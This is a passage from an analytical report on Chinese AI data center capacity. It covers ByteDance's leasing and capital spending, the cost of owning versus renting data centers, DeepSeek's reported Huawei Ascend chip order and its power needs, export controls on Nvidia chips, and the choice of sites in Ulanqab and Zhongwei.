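| Buildings in the June notice | 22–60 MW each, number unknown | ByteDance | Testing firms sought |
| VNET order | About 500 MW | VNET | Reportedly agreed; probably not all built |
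| Bayin campus | 221 MW, perhaps 700 MW by the end of 2027 | VNET | Partly operating; ByteDance's presence is a guess |
| Further capacity in Ulanqab | 5–6 GW | Probably landlords | Reportedly under discussion |

### Capital spending in 2026

The latest reported figure for ByteDance's 2026 capital spending is $70 billion, an amount the company was considering but had not confirmed. In early May, Feng reported the first increase in its plans (*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, 2026), to about 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Later that month, people familiar with the matter said ByteDance was discussing as much as $70 billion, more than double its 2025 spending (Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push*, 2026). In September, it was still considering that sum, according to 鞭牛士Bianews'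 *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026).

ByteDance could probably pay for it. It made a profit of roughly $50 billion in 2025 and another $20 billion in the first half of 2026, slightly less than a year earlier because of its AI spending, The Information reported in *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. In September it also lined up a $29.6 billion bank loan, after originally asking for $20 billion. If the second half of the year were as profitable as the first, its 2026 profit and the loan would total about $70 billion, some three times what DeepSeek has reportedly raised in its two funding rounds.

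青橙财经 links the loan to the proposed campus in Ulanqab, but 鞭牛士Bianews reported that it was mainly for general corporate purposes and that the banks had not yet signed.

High capital spending is not good evidence that ByteDance is moving into owning data centers. Servers count as capital spending even when the company that buys them rents the data center, while rent is normally an operating cost. At Epoch AI's standard rate per gigawatt, ByteDance could spend all $70 billion on servers and network equipment for about 2.7 GW of rented halls without owning a data center.

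### Leases abroad

ByteDance also rents widely outside China. It is the main tenant at a Bridge Data Centres campus in Malaysia and rents space from Green Mountain in Norway. It works with the landlord DayOne in Singapore and Finland. In the United States, TikTok runs in Oracle's data centers in Texas. ByteDance also has plans in Thailand and Australia.

ByteDance's biggest overseas project may be in Ceará, in northeastern Brazil, where Data Centre Magazine describes a $39 billion campus that would start at 200 MW and grow to nearly 1 GW. The cost per gigawatt is close to Epoch's rate for a site including servers, so ByteDance could account for most of the cost by buying the servers, without owning the buildings.

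SemiAnalysis expects the capacity that large Chinese technology companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to about 4 GW. ServerNews gives 4 GW as the current figure, which seems to be a misreading. If so, these companies now lease about 2 GW abroad in total, less than half of what ByteDance alone is estimated to use in China. The 2 GW excludes the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that they rent from Western cloud providers.

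## Whether AI companies should own their data centers or rent them

Among China's largest technology companies, ByteDance mostly rents its data centers, Huawei mostly builds its own, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu do both. DeepSeek reportedly plans to do both as well. Any of these companies can install its own chips in rented space, so the choice is only whether to own the land, the building, and the power and cooling equipment.

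### The case for owning

A company that builds for itself can design the building around its own servers. Chen's *Ulanqab Turns Into China's Top AI Data Center Hub* describes one example, a modular data center in Ulanqab that Alibaba Cloud designed only for AI. Design matters more for AI than for ordinary computing because dense racks need pipes, pumps and a heavy power supply that are expensive to add later. A landlord has a reason to build something more ordinary, since it also has to consider the next tenant. Still, a tenant that takes a whole building can ask for a lot of customization. GDS (2026) told investors in May that its building costs depend partly on specification and cooling technology, so it evidently does not build the same hall for everyone.

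An owner also can't lose its site when a lease ends, or face a higher rent. VNET's managers said in May that rents were stable but might rise later, according to Insider Monkey's *VNET Group, Inc. (NASDAQ:VNET) Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Rents at GDS have been falling. The company expects revenue per square meter to drop by about 3% in the year to the end of 2026, partly because it is still adjusting older contracts to current market prices, according to Statementdog's *GDS Holdings Limited (GDS) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of its August call with investors. Tenants can also secure future space without owning it. GDS lets customers reserve the rest of a site when they sign for part of it, and they had reserved about 600 MW this way by August.

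Owners also avoid paying a landlord's profit, though landlords don't seem to make much from rent. VNET (2026) reported adjusted net income of 7.4 million yuan for the second quarter, on revenue of 2.78 billion. GDS made 838 million yuan in the same quarter, but 960 million came from its share in other companies, mainly DayOne, so the rest of the business lost money. Both landlords are expanding fast, and new halls cost money before they fill up, so these results understate what a full data center earns. GDS expects a return of about 20% on the equity it puts into new projects, but that includes selling or refinancing the finished buildings after about six years. Much of the profit an owner would keep therefore comes from developing the property, and depends on building well and on what the building is worth later.

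The last argument for owning is that a building outlasts the chips inside it. A land right can run for 50 years, while AI chips become outdated within a few. But the land and concrete are the cheaper part. Power and cooling equipment makes up about 70% of GDS's building cost, and it is the part most likely to need changing when new chips use more power. ByteDance's 12-kilowatt cabinets in Datong, for example, can't power the densest AI racks.

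投中网 argues that building is the best value for DeepSeek because its models are growing, it has 129 million monthly users, and renting will soon reach its limits. But 投中网 also says that what DeepSeek rented in the past was computing power. A company that has outgrown rented chips can buy its own and still lease the data center that houses them, so this is mainly an argument for owning servers.

### The case for renting

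Landlords such as GDS and VNET make many of the public arguments for renting, and they have an obvious interest in them.

The simplest argument for renting is that a company can spend the money on chips and research instead. This argument has become more pressing, even for rich companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had capital spending of $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier. All three also had negative free cash flow, for the first time on record, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

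Renting also shifts some of the cost of the move-in period to the landlord. GDS's customers take about 12 months on average to move in and start paying in full. Sean (2026) reported in *GDS Q3 2026* that GDS will build about 12 billion yuan of data centers in 2026 but pay only about 8.5 billion of that within the year, while its suppliers wait for the rest. A company that builds for itself could ask its suppliers for similar terms, but it would have to cover the remaining cost itself while it moves in.

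Landlords say they are better at getting sites ready. VNET's rotating president, Wen Teng, told investors in August that projects now need more power, take longer and are harder to build. In his view, this favors operators that already have power, experience and technical skill (Statementdog, *VNET Group, Inc. (VNET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026). William Huang, GDS's chairman, said the government has become selective about power approvals and tends to favor market leaders. This would put a newcomer like DeepSeek at a disadvantage, but probably not Alibaba or Huawei, which have built data centers for years.

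GDS had secured land for nearly 4 GW by May, but it expects to receive the power quota for these sites only as customers commit to them. A tenant that signs up for a new site may therefore still have to wait for approval.

The freedom to leave a data center is a limited reason to rent one. VNET's leases have an average of seven years left to run, so a tenant can leave sooner than an owner can wear out a building, but not quickly.

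### Owning some and renting the rest

A company can own the capacity it is sure to need for a long time and rent the rest. It then only has to predict its minimum demand, which is easier than predicting the total. It can also rent data centers while it builds its own.

Alibaba shows that combining owned and rented data centers works at a large scale. It designs and builds its own sites and is also one of the landlords' biggest customers. The drawback is that it needs staff to build and run data centers as well as staff to manage landlords. This is a small burden for Alibaba but a larger one for a company that needs only a few hundred megawatts.

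People who favor owning data centers, renting them, or doing some of both disagree mainly about the cost of capital, how long the company will need the building, which option is faster, and who loses money if the space sits empty.

### When owning is cheaper

Owning costs less than renting when:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>) + O < yearly rent

K is the cost per kilowatt of the building, power and cooling equipment, r is the yearly cost of capital, n is the number of years of use, and O is the yearly running cost. The first part of the formula turns K into equal yearly payments, like those on a mortgage, that repay the money with interest over n years.

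GDS builds data centers for about 20,000 yuan per kilowatt, 15% less than it spent on comparable projects three years ago. VNET's cost is probably similar. It plans to spend 10–12 billion yuan in 2026, mainly to deliver 450–500 MW, or roughly 22,000–24,000 yuan per kilowatt.

The rent is harder to find. VNET earned 1.10 billion yuan in the second quarter from wholesale customers, who were using between 687 and 744 MW. That is about 6,200 yuan per kilowatt a year, which probably includes electricity for many tenants. GDS says its rent after running costs is 10–11% of the building cost, or 2,000–2,200 yuan per kilowatt. If VNET keeps 2,100 yuan, the middle of that range, O is about 4,100 yuan.

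At a 6% cost of capital and 15 years of use, the building costs 2,059 yuan a year. Adding the running cost, O, gives 6,159 yuan, almost the same as the rent. The value of O matters little if the owner can run the site as cheaply as a landlord, because a tenant pays for it too. So owning is cheaper if the building costs less than about 2,100 yuan a year. The table gives the building's yearly cost for K = 20,000.

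| Cost of capital (r) | 7 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3,332 | 2,466 | 1,799 | 1,472 |
| 6% | 3,583 | 2,717 | 2,059 | 1,744 |
| 8% | 3,841 | 2,981 | 2,337 | 2,037 |
| 10% | 4,108 | 3,255 | 2,629 | 2,349 |

Owning becomes cheaper after about 12 years at 4% interest, 15 years at 6% and 19 years at 8%. At 10% it takes about 32 years, by which time the owner would almost certainly have replaced much of the equipment. Above 10.5%, owning is never cheaper, because the interest alone is more than 2,100 yuan.

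Landlords' accounts give some idea of a realistic r. GDS's *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) gives net interest of 367 million yuan for the quarter and total debt of 46 billion yuan. That is about 3% a year, or nearly 5% after subtracting its cash from the debt. But GDS funds only about 60% of a project with debt. If the debt costs 4% and shareholders expect the 20% return that GDS aims for, the average cost is a little over 10%.

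A company with large profits and cheap loans, such as ByteDance, could plausibly use a rate of 4–6%. At those rates, owning is cheaper for any capacity it expects to need for 15 years or more. But ByteDance rents nearly everything, so it is either unsure about its needs that far ahead or cares more about something else, such as speed, than about the yearly cost.

DeepSeek's money, by contrast, comes mostly from investors, who probably expect far more than 10% a year from a young AI company. Unless DeepSeek can borrow cheaply against the building, renting is likely to cost less, however long it uses the building.

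A newcomer may also pay more to build. Huang said large orders help GDS get lower prices from suppliers. If DeepSeek paid 24,000 yuan per kilowatt, a fifth more than GDS, it would save almost nothing by owning, even at 6% and 20 years.

The table is unfair to owners because it treats the building as worthless after n years. At 6%, a company that needed the building for only seven years would break even if it then sold it for about 62% of what it cost. GDS has done better than that, selling data centers in 2025 for 13.3 and 16.9 times their yearly operating earnings before depreciation, according to AllMind AI's *GDS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). GDS expects its new capacity to earn about 2,200 yuan per kilowatt a year, so even at the lower multiple it would be worth about 29,000 yuan per kilowatt, well above its cost. But the buildings GDS sold had tenants. An AI company that moved out would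 be selling an empty one, quite possibly when its competitors needed less space too.

### Who pays for an empty hall

A data center's owner bears the whole cost of an empty hall for as long as it stays empty. Under a lease, different companies bear that cost at different times.

The landlord bears part of the cost of unused space while a customer is moving in. At the end of June, customers had committed to 92% of GDS's finished space but were using only 79%. In August, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked whether GDS's take-or-pay terms, which oblige customers to pay even for unused capacity, would protect it if customers' chips arrived late. Daniel Newman, the chief financial officer, replied that delivery dates are fixed, that move-in periods vary by contract, and that GDS assumes an average of four quarters in its forecasts. So a short delay may cost the tenant little, but after the agreed move-in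 period the tenant probably has to pay for the space even if it is unused.

When the lease ends, a large risk returns to the landlord. Over seven years at 2,100 yuan a year, a tenant pays 14,700 yuan per kilowatt towards a building that cost 20,000, which leaves a shortfall even before interest. To recover the rest, the landlord has to renew the lease, find a new tenant or sell the building. The best financial argument for renting when demand is uncertain is that the tenant can leave after paying less than three-quarters of the building's cost.

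GDS limits its risk by starting construction only when it has bookings. If customers don't use their reservations, it is left with unused land, not empty halls. Huang said customers had taken up all their reservations over the previous 12 to 18 months, but demand was rising throughout.

### What a gigawatt costs

Chinese brokers quoted by 投中网 put the cost of a 1 GW site at 160–170 billion yuan, or about $24–25 billion. Epoch AI's standard rate gives $38 billion, or about 258 billion yuan. 投中网 also cites Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as putting American projects at $50–60 billion.

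Much of the gap between the brokers' estimates and Epoch AI's probably comes from the cost of the building. GDS builds for about $3 billion per GW, a quarter of Epoch's allowance for everything except servers and network equipment. ByteDance's Datong budget was similarly low, so building in China seems to be much cheaper than Epoch's rate. Replacing Epoch's figure with GDS's lowers the total to about $29 billion, or 196 billion yuan.

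The rest may come from different definitions of a gigawatt. Epoch's rate is for IT power, but the brokers may mean power for the whole site. At Epoch's ratio of 1.2, a one-gigawatt site has about 830 MW for computing, which would cost about 164 billion yuan at the adjusted rate. This is within the brokers' range, but 投中网 gives no breakdown of their estimate, so the match could be a coincidence.

The price of servers is the least certain part. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates that Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, has 169 MW of IT power and cost $6.4 billion. That is about $38 million per MW, the same as Epoch's estimate for VNET's Bayin campus. Yet Epoch thinks Alibaba's site uses Nvidia H20 chips, while VNET's uses Huawei Ascend 910C chips and has about three times as much computing power per MW. It would be surprising if such different equipment cost the same. Epoch's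 figures are therefore useful for comparing the size of the sites but are not good evidence of what either company paid.

If the brokers are about right, the building accounts for roughly 20 billion of the total 165 billion yuan, or an eighth. The choice between owning and renting therefore affects a much smaller share of the cost in China than the one-third that Epoch's rate implies.

DeepSeek could afford the building. Its two funding rounds reportedly raised about 156 billion yuan, nearly eight times the cost of a 1 GW building without servers. If it borrowed 60% of the cost from a bank, as GDS typically does, it would need only 8 billion yuan of its own. Banks might not offer DeepSeek those terms, though, because GDS has signed leases with large companies and DeepSeek still has little revenue.

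The main difficulty is paying for the servers, which would cost about 145 billion yuan, almost everything DeepSeek has raised. Renting the whole site would save 20 billion yuan, enough to buy servers for about another 140 MW. That is several times the capacity DeepSeek is thought to have now, but only a modest addition to a 1 GW plan.

### How long building takes

Chen reported Alibaba's claim that its modular design, CUBE 5.0, cuts the time to build an AI data center from 6–12 months to 100 days. Landlords give longer times, but their figures usually cover more of the process.

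| Project or method | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's CUBE 5.0 | 100 days | Construction |
| Typical 100 MW site in China (Everlyn and colleagues) | Under 12 months | Delivery of the facility |
| GDS's new contracts | Up to 12 months, then about 12 months to move in | Booking to full use |
| VNET's Bayin campus, eastern buildings | About a year each | Clearing the land to operation |
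| VNET's Bayin campus, western buildings | About two years each, projected | Clearing the land to operation |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site, first three buildings | About 16 months | Groundwork to operation |

The 100 days probably begin when the site is ready and the modules are available, which would leave out the time needed to get land, power and approvals, and perhaps to make the modules. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei took much longer. Satellite images show groundwork there in May 2024, and Epoch judged that three buildings were working by September 2025. Alibaba may not have used the new design in Zhangbei, so this doesn't disprove its claim, but it suggests that 100 days is an unusually good result even for Alibaba.

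Landlords can also buy or design modules, so modular construction is not an advantage that only owners have. Everlyn and colleagues describe it as standard in China, where Tencent was already using its third-generation design in 2014.

Renting is faster when a suitable hall is already standing, but the big listed landlords have few such halls. At the end of June, only about 70 MW of VNET's wholesale capacity was available, including halls under construction. Anyone who wants several hundred megawatts from VNET has to wait for new buildings. VNET plans to deliver the order of about 500 MW it received, probably from ByteDance, between the second half of 2026 and 2028.

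Speed matters because idle chips are expensive. At the brokers' prices, servers cost about 145,000 yuan for each kilowatt they use. If they last five years, each month of delay wastes about 2,400 yuan per kilowatt, which is more than a year's rent for the building after running costs. In the table's best case for owning, with a 4% cost of capital and 20 years of use, the owner saves about 630 yuan per kilowatt a year, and all 20 years of savings are worth about 8,500 yuan today. If the chips had already arrived and building took four months longer than renting, the delay would cost the owner more than those savings.

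A company can avoid some of this loss by ordering its chips later, but then it has less computing power in the meantime. So the option that gets the servers running sooner is usually better, even if it costs somewhat more per year. Building may well be the faster option for Alibaba, which has its own design and long experience.

DeepSeek is more likely to rent, at least at first. If it signed with a landlord by the end of 2026 and got GDS's usual terms, it would have a data hall by the end of 2027, in time for its reported target. Building its own data center could be as quick only if it already had land and power.

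## Whether power and land or chips set the limit

A data center is useful to an AI company only if the company can get chips to put in it. Ma writes in Yicai that Chinese technology companies now compete for land, power and networks. Property consultants such as JLL also describe sites and electricity as increasingly scarce, and landlords agree. VNET has few halls free, and GDS says the government has become selective about power approvals. Consultants and landlords both benefit when customers think sites are hard to find, though they may still be right.

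The opposing view is that China has plenty of places to put AI chips but too few good chips, because the United States restricts sales and Chinese factories can't yet make enough.

Prices in 2026 fit a chip shortage better than a shortage of power or land. In China, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips reportedly rose by about a quarter, to 19 million yuan, while rents at VNET and GDS were flat or falling. Epoch AI puts the price of one B300 at roughly $40,000, or $320,000 for eight, while the whole server costs about $2.8 million in China. The US doesn't allow Nvidia to sell this chip there, so much of the difference probably pays for the risk of smuggling. This suggests a shortage of the best foreign chips, not of all chips. Rents also react slowly because landlords sign multi-year contracts.

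### DeepSeek's order from Huawei

DeepSeek's reported chip order is a more direct test of whether chips set the limit. The company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people. The chips would fill only part of a gigawatt-scale site, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make. DeepSeek has not confirmed the order. The 160,000 figure is recent and rests on that one Bloomberg report. The Next Web had described the order a few days earlier without giving a size or chip model.

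An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with memory, which holds the model and supplies the logic with data. Epoch AI says the 950DT has 144 GB of memory that can deliver 4 terabytes per second. Huawei's product page lists the same speed but only 96 GB. Both versions seem to exist. Epoch expects the chips shipping in 2026 to have 96 GB, because that version needs shorter stacks of memory, which are easier for Chinese factories to make. If so, the order would have about 15 million GB of memory instead of 23 million, and DeepSeek could serve fewer users at once with the same number of chips.

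Memory speed matters because a model answers a user in two stages. It first processes the question, which takes a lot of calculation. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read much of the model from memory again. Huawei designed the 950DT for the second stage. The chip does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but its memory is about as fast. Liang Wenfeng reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had computing power equal to roughly 20,000 H100s. 160,000 950DTs equal about four times that number of H100s in calculations per second and about eight times in memory speed.

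DeepSeek wants the Ascend chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. According to Epoch, it previously tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. It then went back to Nvidia chips. DeepSeek will therefore probably need other chips for training, wherever it puts them.

Huawei links the chips into a system called the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Each cabinet holds 64 chips, 16 cabinets form a group of 1,024, and eight groups form the largest system, with 8,192. DeepSeek's order of 160,000 chips would fill about 19.5 of the largest systems. Huawei's product page currently lists systems of no more than 1,024 chips, and the order would fill about 156 of those.

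Big systems suit DeepSeek's models, which are divided into many "experts" and use only a few of them for each piece of text. DeepSeek can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip has less to store and read. But distant chips communicate over shared network links, which can become congested. Epoch notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to tell how well 8,192 chips work together.

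### How much power the chips need

The power needed for the order is:

number of chips × power per chip × network overhead × PUE

Huawei says a 64-chip cabinet uses about 100 kW, or 1.56 kW per chip, including each chip's share of the ordinary processors and other parts in the cabinet. The order would need 2,500 cabinets, which would use 250 MW.

The network equipment that connects the cabinets uses additional power. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* lists 160 cabinets for a system of 8,192 chips. The chips need only 128, so the other 32 are probably for networking. If those 32 drew as much power per cabinet as the rest, they would add 25% to the power used, but network cabinets usually need less. The middle case below assumes 10% and uses the PUE of GDS's newer data centers.

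| | Network overhead | PUE | IT power | Power for the whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 1.20 | 250 MW | 300 MW |
| Middle | 10% | 1.24 | 275 MW | 341 MW |
| High | 25% | 1.30 | 313 MW | 406 MW |

An estimate for another site gives a similar result. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that about 76,000 of the same chips add 135 MW of IT power to a Huawei campus near Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. That is just under 1.8 kW per chip, and at that rate DeepSeek's order would need 284 MW. The two estimates may not be independent, because Epoch could also have started from Huawei's specification.

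So the order would use between a quarter and two-fifths of 1 GW, depending on the assumptions and on whether the 1 GW includes cooling. Filling the site with this model alone would take about 470,000 to 580,000 chips.

The most obvious explanation for the gap is that DeepSeek can't get more chips. Money is unlikely to be the reason. At Epoch's assumed price of around $20,000 per chip, the order would cost about 22 billion yuan, a seventh of what DeepSeek has reportedly raised. But DeepSeek might also be leaving room on purpose. Huawei plans to release a faster chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, and if DeepSeek expects to fill the site over several years, it has little reason to order everything at the start. It may also want to keep some of the space for training on other chips.

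The gap is also between two plans. Nobody has reported that DeepSeek has a grid connection of any size in Ulanqab. If it ended up with 300 MW instead of 1 GW, power would limit it as much as chips would.

A shortage of good chips also increases the demand for power. At 1.4 kW each, 80,000 H100s would need about 112 MW of IT power. The Huawei chips need about two and a half times as much power to do the same number of calculations. The difference is much smaller for work that depends on memory speed, which is what DeepSeek wants the Huawei chips for. For training, though, a company that can't buy Nvidia chips needs a bigger site as well as more chips.

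### How many chips Huawei can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which only about 320,000 will be 950DTs. DeepSeek's order is half that number. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, limits production. US export controls have restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks before the controls took effect, but Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

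The 950DT can't use most of the stockpile because it needs newer, faster memory. For that it depends on the Chinese manufacturers CXMT and XMC, which Epoch thinks can make enough for about 240,000 chips in 2026, and on smuggled memory for another 80,000. The smuggling figure is a guess based partly on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. Without the smuggled memory, DeepSeek's order would be two-thirds of the year's supply.

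Huawei has other uses for these chips. A building under construction at its campus near Hohhot can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips and will use the Ascend 950 series. If DeepSeek received a quarter of the 950DTs Huawei produces at its 2026 rate, its order would take two years to deliver. Production should be higher in 2027, since CXMT is expected to expand its monthly HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later. Even so, delivery could well take more than a year.

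The chip shortage seems more likely to limit how much of its site DeepSeek can fill than to delay the opening. The site isn't due to open, even in part, until late 2027 or early 2028, and many of the chips could arrive by then.

Huawei's output also looks small next to the data centers that companies want to build. If all 1.5 million Ascend chips used as much power as the 950DT, they would fill about 2.6 GW of data center capacity. Epoch estimates that Huawei makes around 80% of China's AI chips, measured by computing power, so the whole industry's output might fill a little over 3 GW. ByteDance has reportedly discussed 5 to 6 GW in Ulanqab alone, and commitments in the city total 12.5 GW. Those sites will take years to build, and some of the space is for ordinary servers, but Chinese chipmakers would still have to grow quickly to fill them.

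Even if chips are the tighter limit today, they may not remain so. Epoch thinks that with only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's yearly output in 2028 would equal about 1 million H100s, hardly more than the 880,000 it expects for 2026. In an optimistic case for 2030, output would reach 12 to 18 million. In that case, securing land and power now could turn out to be wise, because a site can take years to prepare.

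### What DeepSeek says about its own shortage

The best first-hand evidence for the chip shortage comes from DeepSeek. When it released its V4 models in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version. Baptista reported that DeepSeek blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", which also limited how much of the Pro service it could offer. The company said the price could fall sharply once it had Huawei's Ascend 950 systems.

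In May, DeepSeek made a 75% price cut permanent, which lowered its highest rate from 24 to 6 yuan per million tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. It didn't say whether more Huawei chips were the reason, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut on flagship V4‑Pro AI* (2026). Any additional chips were almost certainly not 950DTs, which Huawei was not due to ship until the last quarter of the year. The 950PR, a related chip with slower memory, was already in mass production and could have helped, but DeepSeek may also have found cheaper ways to run the model or wanted to undercut competitors.

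DeepSeek probably meant chips by "compute capacity," though the term could also cover data center buildings with power. It said the shortage would ease when particular chips arrived, and it didn't mention buildings or electricity.

### ByteDance's suppliers

ByteDance buys AI chips from Huawei and from Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, and has reportedly been in talks with a smaller one, Iluvatar CoreX. Using several suppliers means engineers have to adapt software to each kind of chip. ByteDance's willingness to do this suggests that no single Chinese company can supply enough chips, though it may also want to bargain over prices or avoid depending on Huawei.

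Adding suppliers doesn't necessarily increase the supply of chips, because Cambricon and Huawei compete for the same Chinese HBM. Epoch AI expects Huawei's share of CXMT's output to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other designers expand. If ByteDance moves an order from Huawei to Cambricon, the memory for that order could simply go to Cambricon too. Chips that use ordinary memory, such as the 950PR, avoid this problem but generate answers more slowly.

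ByteDance can use chips abroad more easily than DeepSeek can, because it already leases data centers there. Some of that capacity serves TikTok's users outside China, but ByteDance would have less reason to rent so much abroad if it had plenty of good chips at home.

### The rules on Nvidia chips

The US bans sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but in January 2026 it loosened its rules for an older chip, the H200, and its equivalents. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, would consider each application on its merits instead of normally refusing it. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the US. The seller also had to show that the exports would not delay American customers' orders, and an independent American laboratory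 had to test the chips. The US government charged a 25% tariff on the sales.

Few of the H200 chips reached China. In July, US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived in the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). China did not approve the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent until August (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The US had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

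That condition was hard to meet under the American rules. The January policy applied to chips going to China, and US officials would still normally refuse licenses for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that companies with headquarters in China need a license wherever they operate. Since the US preferred the chips to go to China and China preferred them to go elsewhere, few places suited both governments, except perhaps Hong Kong.

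An allowance of 100,000 H200s would need only about 140 MW, or 3% of ByteDance's estimated capacity in China, but would provide more computing power than DeepSeek's entire order from Huawei. ByteDance could easily have found room for the chips, so chip rules were clearly the limit in this case.

China caused part of the chip shortage itself. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), it had refused most H200 deliveries, and Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks it would rather create demand for Chinese chips. If he is right, the government could ease the shortage by changing its policy, provided the US still allowed the sales and Nvidia was willing to make them.

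In November, it became less likely that Chinese companies could rent Nvidia chips from foreign cloud providers or buy H200s. Early in the month, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China (Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). On November 17, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, his acting successor, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China.

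The day before, the US had announced a new rule, effective immediately, aimed at Chinese companies that use American chips remotely in other countries. Foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Sellers also need new licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and those with pending sales have 90 days to get them, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

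Accounts differ on how strict the rule is. Technopolis News says it bars advanced US chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, which is much stricter than a duty to identify them. The passage Johnson quotes is about training advanced models, so Chinese companies may have more freedom to use the chips for inference.

ByteDance has leases, partners or plans in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, four of the five countries that now need new licenses. DeepSeek has no reported data centers abroad, but it could lose access to rented chips. If ByteDance has to move work back to China, it will need more data halls there and will compete with DeepSeek for Huawei's chips. The licensing rule could make both sites and chips scarcer in China, though probably chips first.

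### Evidence that would settle the question

Finished halls with power but no servers would suggest that chips are scarcer than sites, and chips sitting in warehouses would suggest the opposite. There are no public counts of either, and landlords' occupancy figures come closest. About a fifth of GDS's finished space was unused in June, and racks in the area around Huawei's campus near Hohhot are reportedly about 76% occupied. But empty space doesn't necessarily mean a chip shortage, because some of it belongs to customers who are still moving in, and racks can also be empty for lack of demand.

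The price of new leases would be more useful than landlords' average rents, which include old contracts. If rents for new halls rose quickly while chip prices fell, that would be evidence that sites were becoming the tighter limit. So would refusals of energy quotas, particularly to companies that already had chips on order.

DeepSeek's handling of Huawei's first chip deliveries would be the clearest sign of which limit it faces. If it rushed the chips into rented halls or had to store them, the limit would be its own site. If the site opened on time with 1 GW of power but most of its racks empty, the limit would more likely be chips.

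Huawei's own campus may show sooner whether chips are the limit. Huawei doesn't have to compete with other customers for Ascend chips. One building on the campus passed a completion check in September 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to be running by late December. If satellite images show its cooling fans still idle well into 2027, even Huawei may be short of chips.

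## Why the sites are remote, and whether they can serve users

DeepSeek and ByteDance are both expanding far from most of their users. Ulanqab, a city of about 1.6 million people in the grasslands of Inner Mongolia, is 350 km from Beijing. Zhongwei, a city of about 1.1 million, is at the edge of the Tengger Desert, roughly 1,000 km west of Beijing.

### How the two cities attracted data centers

Ulanqab was a potato-growing center when Huawei agreed in September 2013 to build a cloud data center there, with an initial investment of 1.6 billion yuan. Huawei liked the climate, power and land prices, and short distance to Beijing, according to 投中网. Apple and Alibaba signed agreements in 2018, and the video company Kuaishou followed in 2020. The data center zone now has boulevards named after Apple, Alibaba and Huawei, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026).

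Alibaba and the carmaker XPeng chose Ulanqab early on for a computing center to train self-driving systems, according to Interconnected's *Why China's Road to Self Driving Goes Through Inner Mongolia*. Demand jumped in late 2023, and Alibaba's sites in the city ran out of space, the financial outlet Caixin Global reported. Ulanqab had agreements for 36 computing projects at the end of 2024 and 89 by June 2026. Many are still only agreements. In October, a local official told Xinhua that 22 projects were under construction in the main zone.

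Zhongwei also started in 2013. Amazon chose it from 83 Chinese cities, according to *算力产业“下沉”，五线小城站上AI风口* (胡, 徐 and 陈, 2026), and its cloud project there opened in 2017. Baidu has since built its own AI data center in the city. China Mobile has 14 buildings operating there and 11 under construction, according to *资本涌入中卫，百万人口小城如何卡位AI风口？* (孙, 2026).

So companies were already choosing both cities for ordinary cloud computing about a decade ago. AI has mainly increased the size of the projects.

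### Power, cold air and land

| | Ulanqab | Zhongwei |
|---|---|---|
| Usual quoted power price | 0.32–0.35 yuan per kWh | About 0.36 yuan per kWh |
| Average temperature | 4.3°C | 8.8°C |
| Distance to Beijing | 350 km | About 1,000 km |
| Reported network delay to Beijing | About 4 milliseconds, there and back | 8 milliseconds, probably one way |

The lowest Ulanqab price may not include all charges. 投中网 reports a grid purchase price of 0.3234 yuan for August 2026, but says some data centers pay about 0.358 yuan for delivered power.

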